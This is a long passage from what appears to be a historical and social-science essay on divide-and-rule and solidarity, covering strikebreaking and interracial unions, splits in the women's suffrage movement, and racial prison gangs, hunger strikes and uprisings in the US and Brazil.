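Employers seem to have used whichever workers they could get. Black strikebreaking was less common in years of high European immigration, which suggests that employers treated Black workers and immigrants as substitutes. But some employers also benefited from racial hostility that they hadn't created. Mine owners in Ohio's Hocking Valley set up a fund in the 1870s to bring in Black workers. Residents drove the newcomers out, and the governor then sent the militia, which protected the owners' property as well as their strikebreakers.

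The nationwide steel strike began in September 1919 and collapsed within four months. Its leader, William Z. Foster, estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 Black workers replaced strikers across the country, though he had reason to emphasise outside causes of the strike's failure. In Chicago, steel companies hired 8,000 Black workers on one street and turned away 500 more. White workers broke strikes too, and two scholars writing in 1931 thought strikers noticed Black strikebreakers out of proportion to their numbers.

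Employers also exploited divisions among the white workers. Foster complained that the press portrayed the strike as a movement of foreigners. He replied that most strikers were foreign-born, but so was most of the workforce.

*Racial Conflict and Split Labor Markets*, a study of the organising campaign that led to the strike, attributes the conflict to the split labour market that Bonacich described. Black steelworkers broke the strike in some places, but in Cleveland and Wheeling many joined it. Brown and Boswell (1995), in *Strikebreaking or Solidarity in the Great Steel Strike of 1919*, combined Bonacich's theory with game theory and qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. The method suits the problem because recent migrants might break a strike where the union is weak or hostile but join it where the union is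 strong enough to protect them.

In the later *Racial Competition and Class Solidarity*, Boswell, Brown and Brueggemann conclude that racial competition prevented solidarity where minority workers had recently arrived or where employers practised racist paternalism, offering Black workers protection in return for loyalty. Newly arrived workers had little reason to trust a union that might exclude them once it had won.

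Strikebreakers of any origin did great damage to strikes. Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022) analysed more than 4,500 American strikes from 1881 to 1886 in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*. They found that strikes needed solidarity within the firm to succeed, but solidarity was not enough, and the employer's use of replacement workers best predicted the outcome. Employers probably hired replacements where they already expected to win, which would exaggerate the effect.

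### Docks and packinghouses

Some unions kept Black and white workers on the same side. In New Orleans in 1892, the Triple Alliance of three unions struck for a ten-hour day, overtime pay and preference for union members in hiring. The teamsters were mostly Black, while the scalesmen and packers were mostly white. Employers offered to sign with the scalesmen and packers but not with the teamsters. In Weingast's game, this offer should have split them, but the scalesmen and packers refused it. In November, about 25,000 workers joined a general strike, which won shorter hours and overtime pay but not the hiring preference.

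Unity on the city's docks broke down in the depression that followed. Shipping companies hired Black dockworkers at lower rates, and in 1894 and 1895 white dockworkers attacked them, killing several. In the early 1900s, Black and white unions on the cotton docks agreed to the same rates and an equal share of the work, and cooperation recovered. This history, told in Eric Arnesen's *Waterfront Workers of New Orleans* (1991), is unusually useful evidence because the city and the trade stayed the same while the terms of employment changed. The recovery was incomplete, since Whatley lists Black strikebreaking on the New Orleans docks in 1903 and 1907.

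Local 8 of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, organised Philadelphia's docks in 1913. Its members included Black, Irish and eastern European longshoremen, and its best-known leader, Ben Fletcher, was Black. The union integrated the work gangs, which employers had segregated, and divided its leadership posts between Black and white members. Members wore a button showing they had paid their dues and refused to work beside anyone without one, which gave the union much of the control that a shared hiring hall would have given it. The local lost its power after a lockout in 1922.

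Chicago's meatpacking companies used about 10,000 Black strikebreakers in 1904 and turned to Black strikebreakers again in 1921. By the late 1930s, Black workers held a large share of the jobs, including important ones on the killing floors, where a stoppage could halt a whole plant. The Packinghouse Workers Organizing Committee, founded in 1937 by the CIO, a new labor federation, recruited Black and white workers together and had leaders from both groups.

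In each of these successes, the union tried to stop one group from undercutting the other and gave both groups a share of the work and some say in how the union was run. Boswell and colleagues call the use of Black organisers and officials the "miners' formula", after the coal miners' union. Their presence gave Black members better evidence than speeches about brotherhood that the union would not abandon them after a strike.

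These workers had to organise across racial lines before they could win equal terms, so their unity partly caused the equal treatment. None of their employers had united them by treating them alike. It also helped when Black workers already held many of the jobs, because white workers then had little chance of excluding them. The cannery example suggests that equal pay is most attractive in that situation.

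Bonacich argued that New Deal laws of the 1930s helped to equalise labour costs and encouraged unions to admit Black workers, so the CIO's methods were not the only change affecting the packinghouses. CIO membership also did not end racial hostility. *Segmented Work, Race-Conscious Workers* describes the dangers Black people still faced when they crossed racial boundaries in Detroit, a stronghold of the CIO's car workers.

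### Bacon's Rebellion

Historians have also asked whether lawmakers in colonial Virginia deliberately divided workers. In 1676 Nathaniel Bacon led a revolt against the governor, William Berkeley, and burned Jamestown. He promised freedom to servants and slaves who joined him, and about 80 Black and 20 English men were among the last to hold out. Edmund Morgan argued in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975) that fear of poor, armed white freemen made slavery more attractive to planters, and that lawmakers then encouraged racial contempt to keep poor whites apart from slaves.

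Bacon's Rebellion was not the turning point that popular accounts describe. Bacon's followers wanted war against Native Americans and access to their land, and he had no plan to abolish slavery. Virginia had begun passing slave laws years before the revolt, including a 1662 law that made slavery pass from mother to child. Economic historians such as Russell Menard also attribute the shift to slave labour largely to a shrinking supply of English servants. Lawmakers may still have seen an advantage in dividing the poor.

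### Whether joining a union changes attitudes

In *Labor Unions and White Racial Politics* (2020), Frymer and Grumbach tested whether joining a union changes white workers' racial attitudes today. They argued that leaders of diverse unions have a reason to discourage racial resentment, because they need support from members of all races to win elections and contracts. They measured resentment by asking, for instance, whether Black Americans should work their way up without special favours.

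White union members scored about 5 points lower than other white people on a racial resentment scale from 0 to 100. This could be because less resentful people are more likely to join unions, so Frymer and Grumbach also followed the same people over time. In two surveys covering 2010 to 2016, resentment fell by 4 to 5.5 points among people who joined a union, relative to those who did not. Leaving a union made no clear difference. Changes in income did not explain the result, and joining the military, another organisation where races mix, did not have a similar effect.

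A later test with more data, Yan's (2023) *The minimal effects of union membership on political attitudes*, found that joining a union had no meaningful effect across 59 political, economic and racial attitudes. It used 12 surveys that had re-interviewed the same people, with 20,392 respondents in all. Yan's (2025) *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* extended the data to 14 surveys and 49,638 respondents and again found no substantive effect. Both versions report that a prominent earlier result did not hold up.

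The disagreement may partly concern which unions to count. Yan's data go back to 1956, when many unions were segregated, and Frymer and Grumbach would not expect those unions to reduce resentment. A follow-up chapter, *Unions Can Help White Workers Become More Racially Tolerant*, says that unions have this effect only if they actively promote diversity. That is plausible, but researchers still need to measure what each union does and show that attitudes change only in the active ones. Until then, I would put more weight on Yan's larger sample and assume that membership alone changes attitudes little, if at all.

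These studies measured opinions rather than solidarity. The white packers and scalesmen of New Orleans may have had as low an opinion of Black people as their neighbours did, but they still turned down a separate deal.

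## Partial inclusion and the splits in the women's suffrage movement

Employers in New Orleans offered their separate deal to whole unions, but those in power can also divide a group by letting a few of its members move up. A higher group's boundary is open if members of the lower group can join it individually, and closed if they can't. Token inclusion is close to a closed boundary because the higher group admits only a handful of people.

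Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam tested in 1990 how far a boundary has to open before people stop protesting together. In their experiment, which the social psychologist Rupert Brown describes in *Prejudice* (2011), participants began in a low-status group with a place in a $10 lottery. They could supposedly join a higher group with a $100 lottery by doing well at a decision-making task. The higher group then turned them all down, and participants learned how many of them it might admit after later tests. Some heard there was no limit, others that the quota was 30 percent or 2 percent, and the rest that the group would never admit anyone.

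Participants could accept the decision or protest, for example by demanding a retest for the whole group or writing a joint letter of complaint. Collective protest was most common when the boundary was completely closed. It was relatively uncommon under the 2 percent quota, even though hardly anyone had a realistic chance of promotion.

If people had considered only their own chances, they should have reacted to a 2 percent quota almost as they would to complete exclusion. Perhaps they overestimated their ability, or perhaps the quota made their rejection look like a fair judgement of it. In surveys that Brown cites, people who feel that their group is doing badly tend to want social change, while people who feel only that they themselves are doing badly tend to report stress or depression. By making rejection look fair, an open boundary may turn a complaint about the group's position into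 a personal one.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about the people who narrowly missed promotion. According to Brown, they were the most inclined to protest collectively, but according to the original paper's abstract, they preferred to protest individually. The abstract is probably more reliable, and its account also makes more sense, since someone who was nearly promoted has a good case for a personal appeal.

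In later experiments, the few who did get in gave little support to collective action by those left behind, and there was some evidence that they had begun to identify with the higher group. If so, token inclusion removes able people from the lower group as well as giving the others hope. But all these groups existed only for the experiments, and the participants didn't have much to lose.

### A televised prison

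In *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Reicher and Haslam (2006) followed a similar change over several days. They put 15 men in a mock prison in a London film studio, five as guards and the rest as prisoners, while the BBC filmed them. The guards had better food, beds and uniforms. The researchers told everyone that the guards could promote a suitable prisoner on the third day. After that promotion, the researchers announced there would be no more.

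At first many prisoners tried to impress the guards. One said he wanted to be a guard because guards got all the luxuries. Almost immediately after the promotion, he and his two cellmates began planning against the guards. On the fourth day he threw down his lunch plate and demanded better food, and his cellmates added their own demands. The guards disagreed about how to respond until one of them gave in to a demand for a cigarette. Late on the sixth day the three men broke out of their cell and occupied the guards' quarters, which ended the regime.

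The prisoners' answers to daily questionnaires fit this story. As the days passed, they identified more with each other and became less willing to follow the rules. But their identification began rising on the second day, when promotion was still possible and the guards first had to enforce discipline. The study had no comparison prison where promotion stayed open, so nobody can separate the effect of ending promotion from the effects of bad food, passing time or timid guards.

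Reicher and Haslam acknowledge that the BBC study had low statistical power. In *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, Zimbardo (2006) went further and questioned the scientific legitimacy of research driven by the interests of television. He was not a neutral critic, because the BBC study challenged the conclusions of his own 1971 Stanford prison experiment. Reicher and Haslam reply that the cameras were always present, so they can't explain why behaviour changed. But they accept that some guards held back because they worried about how viewers would see them. The prisoners may therefore have united against unusually weak guards.

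Their unity didn't last. Most of the men agreed to continue as a self-governing commune, but those who had led the revolt felt sidelined and were plotting against it within a day. Three former prisoners and a former guard then proposed a harsher prison with themselves in charge. The researchers stopped the study on the eighth day.

### The amendment that admitted men

In 1866, no state let women vote for president or Congress, and no woman could gain that right through wealth or education. Most states also excluded Black men. That year, campaigners for women's suffrage and Black suffrage founded the American Equal Rights Association to demand votes for everyone, regardless of race or sex.

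The alliance was already strained when Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment in February 1869. The amendment barred states from denying the vote because of race but did not mention sex. It admitted one part of an excluded population, as the French law of 1792 had done by making free men of colour equal to whites while leaving slavery in place.

The association met in New York that May. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and had long supported votes for women, argued that Black men needed the vote more urgently because white mobs were killing Black people. When someone asked whether this was also true of Black women, he agreed, but said they were attacked for being Black, not for being women. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed the amendment, and Stanton complained in openly racist terms that ignorant immigrants and freedmen would make laws for educated women.

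Black women disagreed among themselves. The writer Frances Harper was willing to let Black men get the vote first if the nation could deal with only one question at a time. Two years earlier, the abolitionist Sojourner Truth had warned that if only Black men gained rights, they would become masters over Black women.

By the end of 1869 the movement had split into two rival organisations. Stanton and Anthony's National Woman Suffrage Association opposed the Fifteenth Amendment and soon concentrated on winning a federal amendment for women. Lucy Stone and her husband, Henry Blackwell, helped found the American Woman Suffrage Association, which supported the Fifteenth Amendment and campaigned for women's suffrage mainly at the state level.

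In Weingast's game, the ruler divides the groups by paying one of them to stand aside, but here the white women on both sides gained nothing from the amendment. They split over whether to welcome other people's inclusion while they were still excluded. The split also stemmed from Stanton and Anthony's decision in 1867 to accept help from George Francis Train, a wealthy opponent of Black suffrage, which many of their old allies could not forgive.

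### White votes and educated votes

The two associations merged in 1890 as the National American Woman Suffrage Association. The merger reunited white suffragists but did not restore the alliance of 1866. In 1893 the new association passed a resolution pointing out that literate white women outnumbered all Black voters, and that literate American-born women outnumbered all foreign-born voters.

The racial argument had appeared on both sides of the old split. In 1867 Blackwell, who would soon support the Fifteenth Amendment, told southern legislatures that four million white women could balance the votes of four million Black men and women. His arithmetic was misleading. Suppose a state has 60 white men, 40 Black men and the same numbers of women, and all the men vote:

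| Women who can vote | White voters | Black voters | White share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Those who pass a literacy test | 114 | 52 | 69% |

The last row assumes that 90 percent of white women and 30 percent of Black women pass the test. Giving all women the vote leaves the balance between the races unchanged. Women's suffrage adds to white power only if a larger share of Black women than of white women is kept from voting, so people who supported suffrage as a means to white supremacy also had a reason to accept educational limits.

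Black women founded their own organisations, including the National Association of Colored Women in 1896. They also kept trying to work with white suffragists. Before a suffrage parade in Washington in March 1913, some organisers wanted Black women to march separately at the back because they feared southern white women would otherwise withdraw. The leader of the Illinois delegation told the journalist Ida B. Wells to join the Black section. Wells refused, waited among the spectators, and joined two white allies in the Illinois delegation as it passed. Other Black women marched with their states or professions.

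Tennessee completed ratification of the Nineteenth Amendment on 18 August 1920. *Counting Women's Ballots* (Corder and Wolbrecht, 2016) calls it the largest expansion of the electorate in American history, nearly doubling the number of eligible voters. Yet poll taxes, literacy tests and hostile registrars kept most Black women in the South, like most Black men, from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. When a delegation of Black women asked the National Woman's Party for help in 1921, the party's leader, Alice Paul, told them this was a question of race rather than sex.

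### Propertied women or all adults

Britain's suffragists divided over class. In the early 1900s only about three in five men could vote, and most of them qualified as householders or by paying enough rent. The Women's Social and Political Union, led by Emmeline Pankhurst and her daughter Christabel, demanded votes for women on the same terms as men. Since husbands usually counted as the householders, most wives would still have had no vote. Critics called this demand "votes for ladies" and wanted votes for all adults instead.

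Supporters of the limited demand reasonably replied that if women asked for votes for all adults, Parliament might give votes to all men and stop there. In 1912 the government did introduce a bill that would have extended the vote to more men and included women only if it was amended.

The limited demand also troubled Liberal politicians who favoured women's suffrage in principle, because they feared that propertied women would vote Conservative. Whether a woman thought limited suffrage was better than none therefore depended partly on her party and partly on whether she was likely to get the vote herself.

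Christabel's sister Sylvia organised working women in the East End of London and had close ties to the labour movement. In November 1913 she shared a platform with the Irish socialist James Connolly and spoke in support of locked-out Dublin workers. In January 1914 Christabel expelled Sylvia's East London group from the union. Sylvia, who was not an impartial witness, later wrote that Christabel had called working women the weakest part of their sex and said she wanted picked women. By contrast, the other large suffrage organisation, Millicent Fawcett's National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, helped Labour candidates from 1912, because Labour had refused to support any franchise bill that left women out.

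The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men aged 21 and over. Women had to be at least 30 and, in most cases, to occupy property or be married to a man who did. About 8.4 million women qualified. The age limit kept women a minority of voters after a war that had killed hundreds of thousands of men, and it excluded many of the young women who had worked in munitions factories.

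Most of the campaign's established leaders now had the vote, but Fawcett's organisation continued under a new name and pressed for equal terms, which Parliament granted in 1928. The difference between age and race as barriers may explain why British suffragists kept campaigning for younger women while the National Woman's Party turned away Black women. A woman of 25 would reach the voting age of 30 in five years, and many of the new voters had daughters, whereas a Black woman in Alabama was excluded because of her race, which would not change.

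### What politicians wanted from women's votes

So far this history has treated suffragists as the ones who decided whom to include. The final decision belonged to politicians, nearly all of them men. The political scientist Dawn Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorts countries by how women won the vote:

| Route | Share of countries |
| --- | --- |
| Gradually, after some men had gained it | 44% |
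| Imposed by a conqueror or colonial power | 28% |
| In one reform for all citizens | 15% |
| Hybrid, often when democracy returned | 14% |

She argues that in the gradual cases, politicians supported reform when they faced serious competition and expected women to favour their party. A suffrage movement could tell them how women were likely to vote, and might help get those women to the polls.

On this account, divisions among women matter because they affect what a movement can offer a politician. *Remember the Ladies*, her chapter on the United States, argues that suffrage passed in states that had both competition in the legislature and a broad coalition of women. She traces that coalition through growing membership in a large non-partisan organisation. The chapter also argues that divisions of race, ethnicity, birthplace and class influenced the kind of movement suffragists tried to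 build. A broad movement may have grown because victory looked close, so rising membership does not clearly show what caused the reforms.

Some women had reason not to want a broad movement. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), Teele finds that where political rifts were too deep, suffragists mobilised against their own enfranchisement. In France, republican women worried that Catholic women would vote as their priests wished and endanger the republic. In the United States, Kate Gordon of Louisiana campaigned for women's suffrage for about two decades, then fought the Nineteenth Amendment because it would let the federal government interfere with who voted in the South.

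Gordon also helps with a dispute among historians. Rosalyn Terborg-Penn emphasised the racism of white suffragists and the Black women they pushed aside, while others give more weight to strategy. Ellen DuBois argued in *Feminism and Suffrage* (1978) that the break of 1869, though ugly, gave women a political movement independent of their former allies. Corrine McConnaughy's *Bringing Politics Back In* examines how state governments chose whom to include and exclude, shifting attention from suffragists' beliefs to what politicians stood to gain. In *How the Vote Was Won*, Mead treats racism and elitism as major problems in the western campaigns, but credits their early victories to unsettled regional politics, skilled activism and broad alliances with farmers, labour and progressive reformers.

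The two explanations overlap, since a racist appeal is good strategy only if the audience is racist. Cases where the racism won no votes for suffrage help distinguish them. Stanton's remarks in 1869 gained her nothing obvious and alienated allies she needed. Gordon's opposition could only delay her own vote. Strategy explains the 1893 resolution better than it explains either of these cases.

### Unequal positions within one exclusion

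The rule that women could not vote applied to both a white heiress in Boston and a Black farm worker in Mississippi, but removing it helped them very differently. By the definitions used for the occupied town, the rule was uniform but the women's whole situation was not, because other rules and threats applied only to some of them.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the problem in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that introduced the term "intersectionality". One of her examples is a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so Black women were among the first to go when it later laid people off by seniority. The court would not let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim. It saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, though those women were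 white. Paul had reasoned in much the same way in 1921, when she treated a complaint about Black women's votes as a matter of race and took no further interest.

Crenshaw compares discrimination law to a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with the most disadvantaged at the bottom. A hatch in the ceiling lets out those at the top, who are held back by only one disadvantage. The comparison also fits partial inclusion by law. The Nineteenth Amendment, ratified in 1920, did most for women whose sex was the only legal obstacle to voting.

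The political scientist Cathy Cohen found a similar pattern among Black Americans, a group that faced strong racism from outside. In *The Boundaries of Blackness* (1999), she asked why established Black organisations responded slowly to AIDS even though it was killing many Black people. She distinguished issues that leaders present as affecting every Black person from issues that visibly affect only some, such as AIDS. Many leaders associated AIDS with gay men and people who injected drugs, and thought defending them would damage the group's reputation.

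Cohen called this secondary marginalisation, meaning that members of an excluded group exclude the more vulnerable among them. She linked it to partial inclusion, because leaders who have gained some access to power have a reason to show that their group is respectable. This gives them more reason to disown other members than leaders with no hope of access have.

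## Prisons: racial gangs and joint uprisings

In the BBC's mock prison, the prisoners united after they could no longer be promoted to guard. Real prisoners can never become guards, and those in the same prison live under nearly identical rules. Yet in many American men's prisons, inmates organise by race and fight one another.

The political economist David Skarbek argues in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014) that prison gangs meet two needs. Prisoners need protection from one another, and officials don't provide enough of it. Many also trade in drugs and other banned goods, and they need a way to collect debts because they can't ask a guard to do it. In his view, race is a convenient way to tell who belongs to which gang.

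### How race became a badge of membership

Skarbek points out that American prisons existed for more than a century without powerful gangs. Until the 1960s, prisoners in California relied on an unwritten "convict code" against lying, stealing and failing to pay debts. No organisation enforced it, but a man who broke it lost the support of his friends and risked a beating. In *Covenants without the Sword?*, Skarbek (2016) argues that such a system works only where people know each other's reputations.

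California had a few thousand prisoners in the 1940s and more than 170,000 in 2006, when its average prison held 5,200. If a prisoner can keep track of 200 others, he knows roughly one in three men in a prison of 600, but one in 26 in a prison of 5,200. In the larger prison, most of the others can cheat him without damaging their reputations. As the population grew, violence increased and prisoners formed gangs for protection.

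These gangs now run what Skarbek calls a community responsibility system. Every prisoner has to affiliate with a group, which is responsible for his debts and behaviour. A lender therefore needs to know only the reputation of the borrower's group. If the borrower doesn't pay, his group may pay for him, make him work off the debt, or beat him badly enough to satisfy the lender.

Strangers must be able to identify the group responsible for a man, and they can usually do so at a glance from his race. Skarbek thinks this helps explain why racial segregation among California's prisoners is more serious today than in the 1940s and 1950s.

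Gang leaders also have a reason to prevent race riots. After a riot, officials lock down all members of the racial groups involved, which interrupts the drug trade. Leaders therefore discipline their own members to keep the peace. The lockdowns apply regardless of conduct, so each prisoner shares a fate with others of his race but not with the rest of the prison.

### Prisons without racial gangs

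If Skarbek is right, prisoners in smaller prisons should have less need of gangs. In 2015 the average prison in England and Wales held 710 people, and the largest held fewer than the smallest men's prison in California. The sociologist Coretta Phillips interviewed 110 prisoners at two English prisons and found no organised gangs like California's. One man told her it was "just a fight" when two people fought.

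English prisons are also less diverse, but California's women's prisons help to rule this out as the explanation for the difference. In 2011, the chance that two randomly chosen prisoners in California belonged to different ethnic groups was about 70 percent for both women and men. Yet the women formed small, overlapping "families" instead of gangs and did not segregate themselves by race.

Skarbek attributes this to the small number of women in prison. California had about 5,400 in 2015, compared with more than 127,000 men. But the state kept most of those women in two prisons that were large by English standards. Women may also organise differently for other reasons, although Skarbek cites evidence that women in prison fight at least as often as men there.

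Two other cases support his argument less than he suggests. In Asterisk's *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, he describes South Carolina's smaller system as having no dominant gangs and less segregation, but officials there blamed gangs for a 2018 riot that killed seven prisoners. He also writes that the Soviet Gulag had no prison gangs because its officials left prisoners no autonomy, but historians have described a fraternity of professional criminals in the camps, the *vory*, who had their own code and preyed on other prisoners.

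### When officials do the segregating

California's prison officials also separated prisoners by race, choosing cellmates mainly on that basis for up to 60 days after each arrival or transfer, according to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. California* (2005). They housed Japanese Americans apart from Chinese Americans, and Hispanics from northern California apart from those from the south.

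The state said that segregating prisoners by race prevented gang violence, and called the policy neutral because it segregated everybody equally. The Court rejected the second argument and required the state to justify the policy under the Court's strictest test, but left a lower court to apply that test. The majority warned that segregation could increase the hostility it was supposed to control.

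Texas provides a way to check this. After a prisoner sued, the state agreed in 1977 to integrate its two-person cells, but it did not begin in earnest until 1991. Trulson and Marquart, in *The Caged Melting Pot*, compared assaults between cellmates in mixed and same-race cells:

| Year | Assaults per 1,000 prisoners, mixed cells | Assaults per 1,000 prisoners, same-race cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
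| 1992 | 23 | 19 |
| 1993 | 15 | 17 |
| 1996 | 17 | 19 |
| 1999 | 18 | 21 |

The study's counts show a higher rate of violence in mixed cells than in other cells in both 1991 and 1992, although the study treats 1992 as the only such year. In 1991 the rates were 21 and 15, but integration had barely started. After 1992 the mixed cells were no more violent than the others, and officials found a racial motive in only about a tenth of the assaults between cellmates of different races.

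So most men could apparently share a cell with someone of another race without extra violence. This is weaker evidence about gangs, because Texas could keep confirmed members of racial gangs out of mixed cells, and fights between cellmates differ from fights between groups in a yard. In California, News21's *Integrating California's Prison Cells* (2010) found that cell assignments still mostly followed race five years after the Supreme Court's decision. By then, both officials and the prisoners' own hierarchies were maintaining the division.

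### Attica and Lucasville

Prisoners have sometimes crossed these lines to revolt together. The best-known case is the uprising at Attica, in New York State, from 9 to 13 September 1971. Most of the prisoners were Black or Puerto Rican and nearly all the guards were white, but white prisoners joined the revolt too. Heather Ann Thompson's *Blood in the Water* (2016) is the fullest history.

Prisoners had sent the state a list of demands that summer. In August, after guards at San Quentin in California killed the Black activist George Jackson, many men at Attica sat through breakfast in silence without eating. On 8 September officers took two men to isolation cells, and rumours spread that officers were beating them. The next morning a fight broke out in a corridor, a gate with a faulty weld gave way, and prisoners took over much of the prison.

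Nearly 1,300 prisoners gathered in one yard with their hostages. They elected representatives from each cell block, set up a medical station and organised their own security force. Black Muslims protected the hostages.

The state accepted 28 of the prisoners' proposals but refused a full amnesty for crimes committed during the revolt. Amnesty became more important after an injured guard died on 11 September, because any rebel might now face a murder charge. On 13 September state police and guards stormed the yard and shot dead 29 prisoners and 10 hostages. Prisoners had already killed three fellow prisoners. The revolt lasted only four days, which was too short to show whether the others would have stayed united.

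Rival groups were already organised at the prison in Lucasville, Ohio, before its 11-day revolt in April 1993. The warden had ordered a tuberculosis test, which some Sunni Muslim prisoners refused on religious grounds because it involved injecting a form of alcohol. They seized a cellblock holding about 400 men, not all of whom wanted to take part. The Muslims, the white Aryan Brotherhood and the Black Gangster Disciples each controlled a section, and their leaders negotiated together.

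Staughton Lynd's *Lucasville* (2004) describes slogans such as "Black and white together" on the prison walls. But while the prisoners cooperated against the warden, they also demanded an end to forced racial integration of cells.

Prisoners killed nine other prisoners, some of them suspected informers, and a guard. The revolt ended when the state accepted a 21-point agreement. Prosecutors then offered leniency in return for testimony. Lynd reports that George Skatzes, an Aryan Brotherhood member, refused to testify against the others, while the leader of the Gangster Disciples became a witness for the state. The courts sentenced Skatzes and four other men to death.

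### The Short Corridor at Pelican Bay

California used long-term isolation to break up its prison gangs. *Ashker v. Governor of California*, the plaintiffs' account of a lawsuit by Pelican Bay prisoners, alleges that the state isolated men for years for associating with a gang, even if they took no part in its activities. Obeying the rules did little to end the isolation. The main way out was to inform on other prisoners, which could endanger a man and his family.

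Officials placed the men they considered most influential in the Short Corridor, one part of the isolation unit. This put alleged leaders of rival white, Black, and northern and southern Hispanic gangs near one another. They could not fight, but they could talk from cell to cell, and they found they had the same complaint.

On 1 July 2011 they began a hunger strike with five demands, including an end to group punishment for individual offences and changes to the rules that kept people in isolation. JURIST's *California inmates on hunger strike to protest solitary confinement* (2011) puts peak participation at 6,600. The strikers at Pelican Bay stopped that month in return for woollen caps, wall calendars and some educational opportunities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California prison hunger strike still on* (2011). More than 500 men at three other prisons were still refusing food.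 A second strike followed that autumn.

In August 2012 the leaders wrote an agreement to end hostilities between racial groups in all the state's prisons and jails from 10 October. Ontiveros (2012) recalled Attica when he announced it in *California prisoners make historic call for peace between racial groups*. San Francisco Bay View's *Agreement to End Hostilities* (2021) reprints the 2012 text. The leaders asked prisoners to settle personal disputes by talking, so that these would not become fights between races, as they easily could under the community responsibility system.

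Sitawa Nantambu Jamaa, one of the four main representatives, wrote that nothing could change until the violence stopped, because the authorities used it to keep prisoners from uniting. Skarbek's account of racial gangs doesn't depend on any plan by the authorities to divide prisoners. But officials who locked men down by race strengthened the division, whatever they intended.

### How many joined, and how freely

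The next strike lasted from 8 July to 5 September 2013, according to Perilous Chronicle's *California Prison Hunger Strike* (2013). Portside's *California Prison Officials Say 30,000 Inmates Refuse Meals* (2013) reported that officials counted 30,000 people refusing meals in two thirds of the state's prisons on the first day. Officials soon lowered the count to 29,000, according to ABA Journal's *29,000 California prisoners on hunger strike to protest isolation*.

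Even the lower figure may be too high. The strike coincided with Ramadan, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *California inmates hunger strike to improve prison conditions, 2013* notes that it was hard to tell who was fasting for religious reasons.

The department counted prisoners as hunger strikers only after they had missed nine meals in a row, and 12,421 met that standard, according to Roseville Today's *Mass hunger strike in California prisons* (2013). *Inmates in California enter second week of statewide hunger strike* (Vargas, 2013) reports the department's figure of 2,572 still on strike by 15 July, which is about 9 percent of the first day's total. About 100 continued to the end, by which time state legislators had promised hearings.

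Most of the 29,000 prisoners who refused food on the first day were not in isolation themselves, since California's isolation units held far fewer people. Some had complaints about their own prisons, but many seem to have joined out of solidarity. The number refusing food fell rapidly, which suggests that most were willing to make only a small sacrifice.

Some strikers may not have joined freely. The department blamed gangs for the strike and refused to publish figures for each prison, saying that doing so could put prisoners who didn't take part in extreme danger. The department had an obvious interest in discrediting the protest, but gang leaders who could punish a man for not paying a debt could presumably also punish him for eating during the strike.

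In September 2015 California settled the lawsuit. It agreed to stop isolating people solely for gang affiliation, to use fixed terms of isolation for serious offences, and to review the cases of people already in isolation. Most of those people moved to ordinary prison units. In 2020 the two sides were still arguing about whether to extend the settlement.

It is less clear how far the truce reduced violence. Two years after it began, the prisoners' representatives, who had an interest in saying so, told the San Francisco Bay View that it was holding apart from "a few conflicts here and there". In August 2015 two white prisoners killed Hugo Pinell, a Black prisoner who had recently left decades of isolation, and a riot followed. Neither the representatives' statement nor one killing is enough to show whether the truce worked. A proper test would compare interracial assaults before and after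 October 2012, and allow for the state's decision in 2014 to end lockdowns based on race.

### The First Capital Command in Brazil

In October 1992 police put down a riot at São Paulo's Carandiru prison by killing 111 prisoners. The following August, prisoners at Taubaté, in the same state, founded the First Capital Command, known as the PCC from its Portuguese name. Its statute cited Carandiru and called on prisoners to unite against oppression. In 2001 the PCC used mobile phones to coordinate revolts in 29 prisons at once.

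The massacre gave the PCC's founders a powerful argument for unity, but they also killed prisoners who opposed them. Skarbek reports that prison violence fell substantially after the PCC consolidated its control of São Paulo's prisons in 2006. The gang banned knives, set up courts to settle disputes and replaced gruesome killings with graduated punishments. Brazil's officials provided so little food, safety or supervision that prisoners had good reason to accept another authority.

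Lessing (2017), in *Counterproductive punishment*, explains how a prison gang can control people outside prison. Suppose the gang can do 50 units of harm to a disobedient drug dealer once he is imprisoned. If he has a 20 percent chance of going to prison, the expected harm from disobeying is 10 units. If a crackdown raises that chance to 60 percent, the expected harm rises to 30. Harsher policing can therefore strengthen the gang. Lessing adds that a gang gains leverage over the state because it can start or restrain violence.

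As the PCC spread beyond São Paulo, it met other prison organisations that also claimed to speak for prisoners. Its long truce with Rio de Janeiro's Red Command broke down in 2016. In January 2017 fighting between the PCC and its rivals killed more than 100 people in prisons in northern and north-eastern Brazil. The PCC had united many prisoners against the state, but that unity did not extend to prisoners who followed rival organisations.

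### What rival leaders could agree on

California's gangs divided prisoners by race, but they also made a truce between races easier to arrange. Gang leaders could punish members who disobeyed, so four men could negotiate for thousands. Weingast's game treats each group as a single player, and a gang with this kind of control over its members fits that assumption better than most groups do.

Gangs aren't necessary for an uprising. English prisoners held parts of Manchester's Strangeways prison for 25 days in 1990 without anything like California's gangs. But men in one building can see who has joined them, while prisoners striking across two thirds of a state's prisons have to trust people they can't see.

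Concentrating on one grievance also helped the leaders. They disagreed about who should control the drug trade, but ending indefinite isolation would help all of them without taking territory from any of them. At Lucasville the groups had less in common once the siege was over, and prosecutors could offer to spare one man the death penalty in exchange for evidence against another.

The Short Corridor leaders could reach their agreement because officials had put them within earshot of one another. By 2021 the state had scattered the signatories across its more than 30 prisons. The San Francisco Bay View, a sympathetic newspaper, attributed this to fear of their ability to organise.

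## Anticolonial fronts before and after independence

The rival gang leaders at Pelican Bay wanted the same concession from California, and none of them expected to govern the state. Anticolonial movements wanted to take over a government that only some of them could lead. Many still formed fronts, or alliances of organisations against one colonial power, but many of these fronts broke up around independence, as Haiti's had after 1804.

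### When France refused equality

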